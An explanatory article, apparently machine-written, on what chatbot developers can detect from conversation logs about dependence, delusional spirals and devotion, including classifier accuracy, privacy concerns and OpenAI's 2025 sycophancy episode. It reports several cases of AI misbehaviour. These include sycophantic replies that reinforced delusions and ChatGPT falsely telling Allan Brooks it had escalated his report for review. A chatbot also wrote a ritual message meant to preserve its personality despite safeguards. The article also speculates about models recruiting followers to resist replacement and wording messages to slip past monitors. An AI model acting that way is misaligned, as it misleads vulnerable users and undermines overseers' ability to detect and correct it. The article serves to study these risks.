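# What developers can and cannot detect about harmful chatbot relationships from conversation logs

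## What conversation monitors are and what they look for

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude generate replies with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a conversation. The companies that run chatbots store most of what users and models write. In 2025 newspapers reported on people who had developed delusions or harmed themselves during intensive chatbot use. The press called this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) reports that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms ranging from dependency to suicide. A month later 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards.

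In many of these cases the company held the conversations on its own servers and might have been able to notice what was happening. A conversation monitor is any automated or human system that checks stored or live conversations for harmful patterns. Developers already run monitors for spam, malware and child abuse material. A harmful relationship is harder to define than any of these, and it often develops over many messages that each look harmless.

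### From a message to a log

When a user sends a message, the app passes it to the company's servers. The model has no memory between messages, so software on the servers gives it the earlier conversation each time, along with the new message and the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that the user does not normally see. Some products also add notes from past chats. The model processes all of this as one long text and produces a reply, which the server sends back to the user. The company's systems therefore handle the full text of both the user's messages and the model's replies in readable form.

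The conversation log is the stored text of these exchanges, with its timestamps and account data. Moore and colleagues obtained logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. ChatGPT's export format records the time of each message and the exact model that replied. It stores a conversation as a tree, because regenerating a reply or editing an old message starts a new branch. Some entries are marked "hidden," which means the user never sees them, though they can influence the reply. Participants who sent a PDF or word-processor file instead gave the researchers the words but no timestamps, so a developer starts with a fuller record than most outside researchers get.

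According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay on the account until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it needs to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the account. It may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety. Some business customers have zero data retention, a contractual promise that the company does not store prompts and responses after answering a request, with stated exceptions.

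### Where a monitor can sit

A live check runs during a conversation, so it can change what the user reads. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models that check conversations in real time, each for a specific kind of violation. If one detects a problem, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a related plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at greater length before they answer. Live checks also have to use little compute, since Anthropic's classifiers must process trillions of tokens (word fragments).

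A later scan works on stored chats, so it can be slower. It can also combine one user's conversations over weeks, which is called account-level monitoring. Anthropic does a version of this with hierarchical summaries, in which a model summarizes each interaction and a further pass over the summaries checks for concerns that appear only in aggregate. The company names computer use and cyber misuse as the targets. OpenAI describes work on "safety summaries" for risk that becomes clear only over time, and says this work focuses on self-harm and harm to others. Neither company mentions dependence or delusion as a target in these descriptions.

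A developer can also study a sample of chats without singling anyone out. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software then groups similar summaries, discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model describe the groups that remain. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To protect privacy, the tool is designed to leave out any pattern confined to one user.

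At least one such study still followed individual users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They kept only the labels, but linked them to internal user identifiers to follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months.

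Human review is the remaining option, but Tamkin and colleagues explain that it cannot cover everything because users send millions of messages a day, many are private, and some would distress the person reading them. People can realistically read only a small selection, such as messages that software has already flagged. Moore and colleagues did this for their most sensitive category. Their software flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers read them all and confirmed 69.

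### Dependence, delusional spirals and devotion

Dependence is reliance on a chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing, obligations or judgement. In an invented example, a woman writes that she has cancelled dinner with her sister again because talking to the chatbot is easier. She also asks what to tell her manager because she no longer trusts herself to decide. The chatbot answers that it is always there for her and drafts the message to her manager.

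Researchers define dependence differently. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rate reliance on a scale from habitual checking to being unable to get through the day without the chatbot. Phang and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT, look for dependence on the model for emotional validation or support. Someone who cannot write an email without the chatbot but has no emotional attachment to it might register on the Claude measure but not the ChatGPT one. Two companies could therefore report different rates of "dependence" for the same users.

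A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up and reinforce a false belief. Suppose a man asks whether the repeated digits on his electricity bill mean anything. The chatbot calls the observation remarkable and proposes a code. Two hundred messages later, he writes that he has decoded a signal hidden in the power grid, and the chatbot compares him to Newton.

The American Psychiatric Association's manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. A label on a single message cannot test whether a belief is fixed. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the logs of 19 users with delusional episodes, therefore used a definition that a reader can apply to text: apparent belief in something physically or logically impossible, or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and figures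 of speech. This definition is workable, but it measures how strange a claim is rather than how firmly someone believes it.

Devotion is attachment strong enough that a user defers to a chatbot or acts on its behalf. For example, a user might write that he will stay in his marriage or leave it, whichever the chatbot prefers, and then ask how to stop the company from replacing the chatbot with a newer version. The chatbot might thank him for his loyalty and suggest a letter-writing campaign.

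Sharma and colleagues measure attachment separately from what they call authority projection, where a user treats the chatbot as a superior. In one group of conversations they studied, users addressed Claude as "Master" or "guru" and asked permission for basic decisions, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. The researchers count deference as a factor that may make harm more likely, but not as harmful in itself, since people defer to doctors every day.

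### Whose words the monitor scores

A monitor can score the user's words, the chatbot's words, or how the two interact. Phang and colleagues did all three, using 25 classifiers. Five checked the whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness, 12 checked the user's messages, six checked the chatbot's messages, and two checked a user message together with its reply.

Scores on the user's messages help developers find people who may be in trouble. If the chatbot had told the man with the electricity bill that the digits were a coincidence and he had still insisted otherwise, his messages would deserve a flag even though the model had behaved well. Developers can test the product itself by scoring the model's messages. A chatbot that tells a teenager it is conscious has failed, whether or not the teenager believes it.

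OpenAI assesses signs of distress in users separately from the quality of the model's replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a taxonomy for spotting users who may be showing signs of serious mental health problems. It separately estimates that the model's replies fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often than before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* covers only the model. On a test of emotional reliance, where higher is better, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Even a perfect score would not show how many users are dependent on ChatGPT, and that number could rise while the score improves.

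The pattern between user and model is closest to what "spiral" means, and detecting it requires the most text. Scoring long conversations can also introduce bias. In one version of their method, Phang and colleagues marked a conversation as positive if any single message in it was positive. They acknowledge that this biases the results towards false positives in long conversations, which have more chances to trigger the classifier. Delusional spirals are usually long, so a monitor built this way will flag many of them partly because of their length, and will also flag long conversations that aren't delusional spirals.

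### How a language model works as a classifier

A classifier is a program that labels a message or conversation as showing a given pattern or not. A positive result is called a flag. Developers used to train a separate classifier for each pattern, but now they can give a general language model written instructions instead.

Moore and colleagues show the procedure in detail. They wrote 28 definitions, some for user messages and others for chatbot messages, and gave each up to 12 positive and negative examples with reasons. The definitions contain many exclusions. For example, the one for a chatbot that reflects the user's words back leaves out cases where the user asked for a summary. A model from Google's Gemini family then read each target message with the three messages before it. It had to write a short rationale, quote the words that supported its decision, and give a score from 0 (clearly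 absent) to 10 (unmistakable).

The software raises a flag when the score is above a set threshold. Moore and colleagues used 7 for most patterns, and 9 for those concerned with self-harm and violence, because they wanted few false flags in their counts. A developer trying to reach people in danger might well choose a lower threshold, which misses fewer real cases but sends more harmless conversations to review.

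To save money, developers often put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. Sharma and colleagues first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, then had a stronger model rate problems in the rest from "none" to "severe". The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so about a tenth of them never reached the stronger model.

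Precision and recall describe how well a classifier does. Precision is the share of flagged items that really show the pattern, and recall is the share of items showing the pattern that the classifier flags. The base rate is how common the pattern is among everything examined. Moore and colleagues checked their classifier against human raters on 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each definition:

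| | Raters found the pattern | Raters did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier raised a flag | 19 (true flags) | 30 (false flags) |
| Classifier raised no flag | 6 (missed) | 225 (correctly left alone) |

Of the 49 positives the classifier flagged, 19 were correct, a precision of 39%. It found 19 of the 25 true positives, a recall of 76%. The base rate was 25 out of 280, about 9%, in logs from people who had already reported harm. These patterns are much rarer among ordinary users, so precision would be lower for them even if the classifier worked equally well. The labels treated as true in the table are the majority view of three people who read the text, and they agreed often but far from always.

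### Three causes of the same text

One participant in the same study asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, and the chatbot wrote one. The participant pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it, and the chatbot said the message had caused "emergent behavior". A good monitor would flag these conversations, but at least three different things could have produced them.

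The user may already have been ill, or becoming ill, and would have built a delusion around whatever was available. Mehta and colleagues treat this as the main alternative to their own explanation. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them, and in 1919 psychiatrists were already writing about patients who believed an "influencing machine" was persecuting them.

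Another possibility is that the chatbot wrote the ritual message because the user wanted one and the model had been trained to please. Developers collect human judgements of which replies are better and train the model towards replies that score well. People tend to like agreement, so this can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when that makes replies less accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual.

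Alternatively, the model may have been pursuing a goal through the user. If it had somehow acquired the aim of staying in service or avoiding changes to its behaviour, it could cultivate people who would help it, and the ritual message would serve that aim. Mehta and colleagues do not test for this, and they state that their labels describe a chatbot's output, not its internal state.

Each cause calls for a different remedy: help for the user, a change in training, or an investigation of the model itself. The causes can also combine, since a flattering model may do the most damage to someone who is already unwell. The log contains only what both sides wrote, not the user's medical history, the rest of their life, or the computation behind the model's replies.

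Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's delusional statements help predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. This is evidence against the view that the chatbot merely echoed its users, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot caused their later delusional statements. A worsening illness that the log doesn't record could explain both the user's statements and the chatbot's. The experiment that would settle the matter would be unethical because it would require deliberately feeding delusions to vulnerable people.

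It is even harder to distinguish a model that is trying to please the user from one that is pursuing a goal. Developers might look for moments when the two should behave differently, such as when the user wants to drop the ritual and the chatbot keeps pressing it. That would not be decisive, because the chatbot might just be continuing the pattern of its earlier messages. The strongest influence Mehta and colleagues found in their logs was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

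## Four views of what monitoring can achieve

A developer might be able to interrupt a delusional spiral without knowing whether illness, flattery or a hidden goal produced it. People disagree about how much monitoring could achieve. Some think developers could catch much of the harm with tools they already have. Others think developers can learn a good deal from logs about millions of users as a group, but little about any one of them. A third view is that reading the conversations is itself harmful, and a fourth is that methods that work on today's chatbots won't work on a model that hides what it is doing. Some people hold more than one of these views.

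### Developers can catch this with the tools they have

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, holds a practical form of this view. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reviewed the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner whom ChatGPT had convinced that the world's fate depended on him. Classifiers that OpenAI had built repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Futurism reported that the classifiers came from OpenAI's research with MIT and that the company had not said whether it was using them on its own traffic.

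In Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Adler complains that the tools' "signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." He wants companies to state what their models should not do, measure whether it happens, and then act. He doesn't think the problems are "impossible to solve," and he thinks the delusions are too common and follow too clear a pattern to be a glitch.

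For this, a classifier only has to detect that ChatGPT agrees with Brooks far too much, not diagnose him. The responses Adler recommends are also mild, such as nudging people to end a long session and start a fresh chat, so they would do little harm to a novelist flagged by mistake.

The view holds only if the trouble appears in the model's wording and the classifier rarely flags ordinary conversations. The Brooks chats can't show that the second condition holds, because Adler chose them after they had gone wrong. A classifier that constantly flags messages in a disastrous conversation might also flag many harmless conversations.

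Monitoring also requires someone to act on what it finds. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, described the psychological harm and asked them to escalate his case. They sent generic replies, including advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. A better classifier would not have helped much if its flags had gone to the same support staff.

A more ambitious form of this view concerns models that win people over on purpose, which worries some safety researchers. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that a system with almost any goal has a reason to influence people who could protect it, because the goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. The paper calls influence through appeal and prestige "soft power," and its examples include AI girlfriends and boyfriends, AI-led religions and AI-led media campaigns. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022)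 describes personal assistants that manipulate their users emotionally and take on more and more decisions, until they effectively control large corporations.

A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers would be badly placed to do this, because it can reach potential followers only through words that the developer's computers generate and, in most cases, store. One devoted user would give it little power, so it would have to recruit many, and every recruit would add to the record. The appeals might well resemble each other, since the same model would be writing all of them. The developer would have transcripts for all the followers, which nobody has when a human cult leader talks to followers in private. It could also retrain the model or take it off the servers, which would stop the appeals in every conversation on the same day.

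This chokepoint argument rests on several premises:

- The recruitment happens in chats that the developer hosts and can read. If anyone can download a model and run it on a private computer, the developer sees nothing and has nothing to switch off.
- The recruitment leaves signs in the text, and the model cannot keep them out.
- The developer looks for those signs and recognises them while the followers are still few.
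- The developer is willing and able to withdraw the model when its followers object.

OpenAI has already had some trouble with the last of these. The LessWrong post *AI craziness mitigation efforts* recounts that the company tried to replace its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, but reversed course after users protested. People liked the product, so this could happen without GPT-4o having a goal of its own. OpenAI could still withdraw the model, but the protest made doing so harder, and a model that deliberately cultivated loyalty could presumably make it harder still.

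Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what its followers already believe. Nolan recounts the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious entity inside its software. He told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood," and police shot him dead later that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. A developer that removes a model its users think is alive has to expect some of them to see the removal as a killing.

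### Logs measure populations, not persons

Moore and colleagues recommend their classifier, described in the previous section, only for "broad statistics, or as a filtering step before human annotation." Their definitions describe what happened to people who had already reported harm. The researchers do not claim these definitions can separate delusional conversations from ordinary ones, because several of the patterns also appear in harmless chats.

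A classifier's mistakes matter less for a total than for a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of a million users are in a delusional spiral, and that a classifier flags 80% of them along with 1% of everyone else. It flags 800 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so 1.079% of all users carry a flag. A developer that knows both error rates can work back to the true share:

(1.079% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.1%, or 1,000 people.

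The total is right, and the developer still cannot tell which of the 10,790 flagged users are the 800.

Even the estimated total is unreliable when the pattern is this rare. If the classifier actually flags 1.05% of unaffected users but the developer believes it flags 1%, the same calculation gives about 1,630 people instead of 1,000. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any proportion based on a language model's labels. Developers can use logs to measure a population more reliably than to assess one person, but the population estimates aren't very reliable either.

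Some of the errors come from how people write. Users refer to suicide in euphemisms, and Moore and colleagues had to revise their instructions many times before the classifier could distinguish roleplay from sincere statements reasonably well. Sometimes the two can't be clearly separated. One of the participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

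People also conceal things. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) notes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked, even though clinicians train to assess the risk. Some harm involves no alarming words, such as the compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people listed in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health. Timestamps would show that someone was typing at four every morning, but not whether that person's mental health was deteriorating or they worked nights.

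A classifier's random errors tend to average out over the thousands of messages a developer has from a heavy user, but repeated errors do not. For example, a novelist writing about a prophet would set off the same false flag in every session, and more data would only make the developer more confident in it. Whether the view holds for one user therefore depends on how many of the classifier's errors repeat.

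Monitoring could still help individuals. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and intervene directly in the conversation. They object to relying on the software alone, so the practical limit is how many trained people a company will pay to read the chats.

### Reading intimate conversations does harm of its own

Much of the recent argument about privacy comes from Canada. Before Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, OpenAI had flagged and banned the killer's account but had not told the police, because it judged that the activity fell short of an "imminent and credible risk" of serious harm. Ministers threatened to regulate. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, replied that rules about what a chatbot may output are very different from rules that make companies monitor what users say and report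 more of it. He fears "heightened corporate surveillance" and expects the same duty to spread to emails and text messages, since technology companies handle almost everything people write. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them.

The Canadian civil-liberties group JCCF (2026) warns that such proposals could bring private AI conversations under state surveillance and control. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, also Canadian, argues that mandatory reporting is a last resort that applies only once harm is imminent, and that it draws attention away from how companies design the product.

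Chat records exist even if no one reports anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and argues that police and private litigants will eventually seek whatever a company stores. Police already use "keyword" warrants, which order a search company to identify everyone who typed a given phrase. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations. Monitoring would make such requests more attractive, because its flags would already pick out users who seem distressed or delusional.

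Users have little legal protection for what they tell a chatbot. Christakis (2026) observes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that people confide in systems "not governed by anything resembling professional secrecy." An interviewee tells Scientific American that a court can subpoena a therapist too, but a therapist at least works under confidentiality laws.

The argument most relevant to monitoring is that intervention could make users less candid. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, point out that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear that someone will intervene without their consent. These people may speak openly to a chatbot, partly because its provider generally does not call the police. If providers began to do so, some of the users at greatest risk might stop disclosing that risk, which would deprive them of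 an outlet and remove the messages that monitoring is meant to detect. Miers and Yeh also expect companies that fear lawsuits to push a crisis number at the first mention of distress or end the conversation, which could make the distress worse. In *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots*, Edgcomb raises a similar problem in clinical care, where a system may predict a relapse into psychosis and prompt interventions that the patient rejects.

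These authors have different objections. EFF wants laws that minimise what companies collect and keep, which conflicts directly with monitoring accounts over weeks or months. Geist accepts that companies monitor their users, but asks them to publish their standards and yearly figures on how often they report to the authorities. Miers and Yeh speak well of software that flags risk so that trained people can step in.

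Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, goes further than the others. According to Gizmodo, he thinks an app that looks like a private conversation should be one. His chatbot, Confer, encrypts prompts and responses so that companies cannot access them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the key stays on the user's device. A company that offered only this kind of chat would have no readable logs on its servers to scan later.

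The privacy case against monitoring holds only if people write differently when they know someone may read their chats, and if the resulting loss outweighs the harm that monitoring prevents. The two are hard to compare because a company can't count the conversations that people were too wary to have, or the spirals in chats it couldn't read. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives some support to monitoring. It lists strong privacy protections that keep valuable information from developers as one way an assistant can favour one party too much.

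Brooks, however, wanted OpenAI to read his chats. A button that sends a conversation for human review would probably satisfy most of these critics. It would be less useful to someone who still believes the delusion and sees nothing to report.

### Careless flattery is the easy case

A sycophantic model flatters users openly, so a classifier can detect the flattery and a developer can train the model to stop. Some safety researchers think this is weak evidence that monitoring would work on a model that pursues followers and can account for its developer reading the logs. Such a model could avoid wording that triggers flags, focus on receptive users and keep each message unremarkable. A drop in flags could then mean either that the manipulation had stopped or that it had become harder to detect.

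In a simple model of how uncooperative AI behaviour spreads, EleutherAI, an AI research group, assumes that developers can work on fixing only the misbehaviour that someone has documented. The group uses "evasion" to mean both active attempts to avoid observation and the growing difficulty of observing more complex systems. Misbehaviour can therefore go undetected even when a model isn't trying to hide it. For example, if a developer keeps training a model until a classifier stops flagging it, any misbehaviour that remains is the kind the classifier doesn't detect.

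Manipulation could also look like good service in the logs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a scenario in which users delegate more and more to an assistant that manipulates them and gives them biased information. Other users do the same because their assistant's advice is good, and the two cases might be hard to tell apart without knowing which advice was biased.

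Researchers disagree about the risk of AI systems persuading staff inside AI companies. In a survey of eight experts reported in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), those who gave low estimates of this risk tended to cite the difficulty of evading persuasion monitors. The survey did not cover persuasion of the general public, so it bears only indirectly on chatbot users.

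One reasonable objection to the pessimistic view is that a model trying to recruit followers has to change what people do, and users write about those changes themselves. The model has much more control over its own wording than over whether a man announces that he has left his job to spread its message. If it asked followers to keep quiet, that request would be in the log too. Concealment would probably also slow recruitment, because open declarations of love are more effective than hints. The pessimistic view requires a model that has this aim, detects or infers that it is being monitored, and can still win people over without leaving recognisable signs in its own messages or theirs.

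### The questions that divide them

The first disagreement is over whether harmful relationships show up in the text of conversations. Adler's proposals and the chokepoint argument both fail if dependence or devotion can grow through messages that look ordinary. The logs of people who came to harm are the obvious place to check, but they can't settle the question alone, because people whose conversations looked ordinary are less likely to have been noticed.

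How accurate a classifier has to be depends on what follows a flag. An error rate that is acceptable for suggesting a break is too high for sending the police. Laidlaw, who sits on a Canadian advisory group on online safety, told The Logic that companies risk either sharing intimate conversations on the slightest suspicion or missing the next tragedy. Adler can accept a less accurate classifier than a minister who wants police reports, so the two do not really disagree about the technology.

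A developer can monitor only the chats it hosts and can read, and stricter monitoring gives users who want privacy a reason to move to an encrypted service or a model on their own computer. Those who move might include the people most attached to a particular chatbot, who have the most to lose if the developer changes it.

The disagreement about evasion concerns future models as much as current ones. A developer could test a monitor by giving a model a reason to recruit people and a reason to hide it, then counting how often the monitor detects the recruitment. The result would apply only to that model and that monitor, and the next model might be better at hiding.

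Action depends partly on a developer's willingness to intervene. OpenAI had received Brooks's own complaint and had flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and people criticise how it responded. More detection would not have changed either outcome without a different rule for responding.

Finally, outsiders have to trust companies on most of this. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Georgetown Law (2025) notes that OpenAI did not describe in detail how it identified problematic exchanges or commit to updating its figures regularly. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported any harm. These cases would help outsiders distinguish warning signs that come before harm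 from those that usually don't.

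## What OpenAI could have seen in 2025

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI could have learned from its own research, emails from users, feedback on new models and complaints to its support staff that some people's relationships with ChatGPT were going wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

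### March: a study of heavy users

In March, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint study, OpenAI's first on its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In the half that used real traffic, Phang and colleagues compared "power users" of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of other voice users in late 2024. An account became a power user the first time it ranked among the day's top 1,000 senders of voice messages, and the researchers followed it for the rest of the study. They also showed both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses.

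Even among the power users, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The most affected tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers could compare the classifiers' labels with survey answers for about 400 users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, so the labels at least roughly matched what people said about themselves. A small group showed more emotional cues over the weeks, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in the users' lives had caused the change.

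The other half was a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a choice of topics (personal, impersonal or free). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

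People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. The link was steepest for emotional dependence. The effect of chatbot type was less clear. At equal usage, voice users were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than text users, but these advantages faded as daily use rose.

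The trial did not show that heavy use causes harm. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to chat, and those with less social contact at the start tended to chat longer. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, so time accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change (0.217² ≈ 0.047). The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

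The trial also did not include anyone whose use resembled the cases that later reached the newspapers. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Allan Brooks, whose chats Adler later studied, spent about 300 hours in one conversation over three or four weeks, which is more than ten hours a day. The questionnaires did not ask about false beliefs either. In March, the study therefore gave OpenAI a reason to look closely at its heaviest users, but much less warning of delusions. Phang and colleagues recommended looking closely at those users because harm to a small group can disappear in an average over everyone.

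The safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea went no further until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

A break reminder is a simple measure that needs little proof, though the colleagues had a point about rigour. The software only has to track how long someone has been chatting, so it needs no classifier and nobody has to read the conversations. OpenAI lacked evidence that a reminder would work, and someone who believes the world depends on him may dismiss it. The company could have tested this by showing the reminder to half of its heaviest users and comparing them with the other half.

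### March: emails to executives

In the same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior staff and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before.

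These emails are the earliest dated sign in the reporting that OpenAI's leaders knew of something like delusional spirals. They came from delighted users, and they couldn't show how common the problem was because most people in a spiral presumably don't email the chief executive. They were still good leads, because OpenAI could have asked the senders for permission to read their conversations, noted what ChatGPT's replies had in common and searched for the same patterns in other conversations. Moore and colleagues later wrote their definitions with the logs of only 19 people. The Times reporters do not say whether anyone at OpenAI followed up on the emails in this way in March.

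Some employees had worried about attachment for years. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and its users became distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her tests and the Replika episode are better evidence that employees expected dependence and dangerous advice than that anyone expected a chatbot to talk healthy people into delusions.

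### April: the update that flattered everyone

On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used by default. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem from the following week, explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

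The results were easy to see. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples, including one in which a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

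OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Standard test sets measured maths, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- Small live trials compared how users reacted to the new and old versions.
- Staff also chatted with the model and judged how it felt, which the company calls a "vibe check."

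None of these specifically measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but it admits that this work was not yet part of its launch process. It had published a large study of emotional dependence a month before the release, but did not test the model for it.

According to the post-mortem, expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. If the employees are right, OpenAI had detected the sycophancy before launch and released the model anyway.

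It did so because the live trial looked good. Users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. But someone in a delusional spiral also comes back every day and enjoys what he reads, so he would have counted as a success by OpenAI's measures. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI conceded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

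OpenAI caught the April fault within days partly because the update reached all users and many mocked it in public. One user proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A fault that seriously affects one user in 10,000 causes no comparable outcry, and the people affected may be the least likely to complain.

The withdrawal also left much of the problem in place. OpenAI described the restored March version as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's leaders therefore knew from the end of April that their default model flattered people too much, and hundreds of millions of people went on using it.

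### May: Allan Brooks

In May, over about three weeks and more than a million words, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Adler found that it also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, told him to contact the US National Security Agency, and treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. Wilkins adds in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks went without food and sleep to keep talking, and emailed safety officials across North America about his findings. Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him break free of these beliefs.

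He then tried to report what had happened, first through ChatGPT itself. When he wrote that OpenAI needed to know immediately, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. He doubted this and asked whether it was true. ChatGPT answered that his distressed language had automatically raised a critical flag and that it had raised another manually. When he asked for the status of his report a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident."

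ChatGPT made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no way to send a conversation to a human reviewer or check whether an automatic system has flagged it. ChatGPT's assurances are therefore not evidence of whether Brooks's chats were flagged.

The false assurances could also have kept OpenAI from hearing about the case, because a user who thinks the staff already have his report has little reason to send another. Adler mentions a second user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, and who died in a confrontation with police in April. Requests like these are among the easiest things to find in a log. OpenAI could have searched for users who asked ChatGPT to report a conversation to the company, without having to define a delusion. The search would also have found many complaints about bad recipes and broken code, but users who ask for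 a review have, in effect, agreed to have their conversations read.

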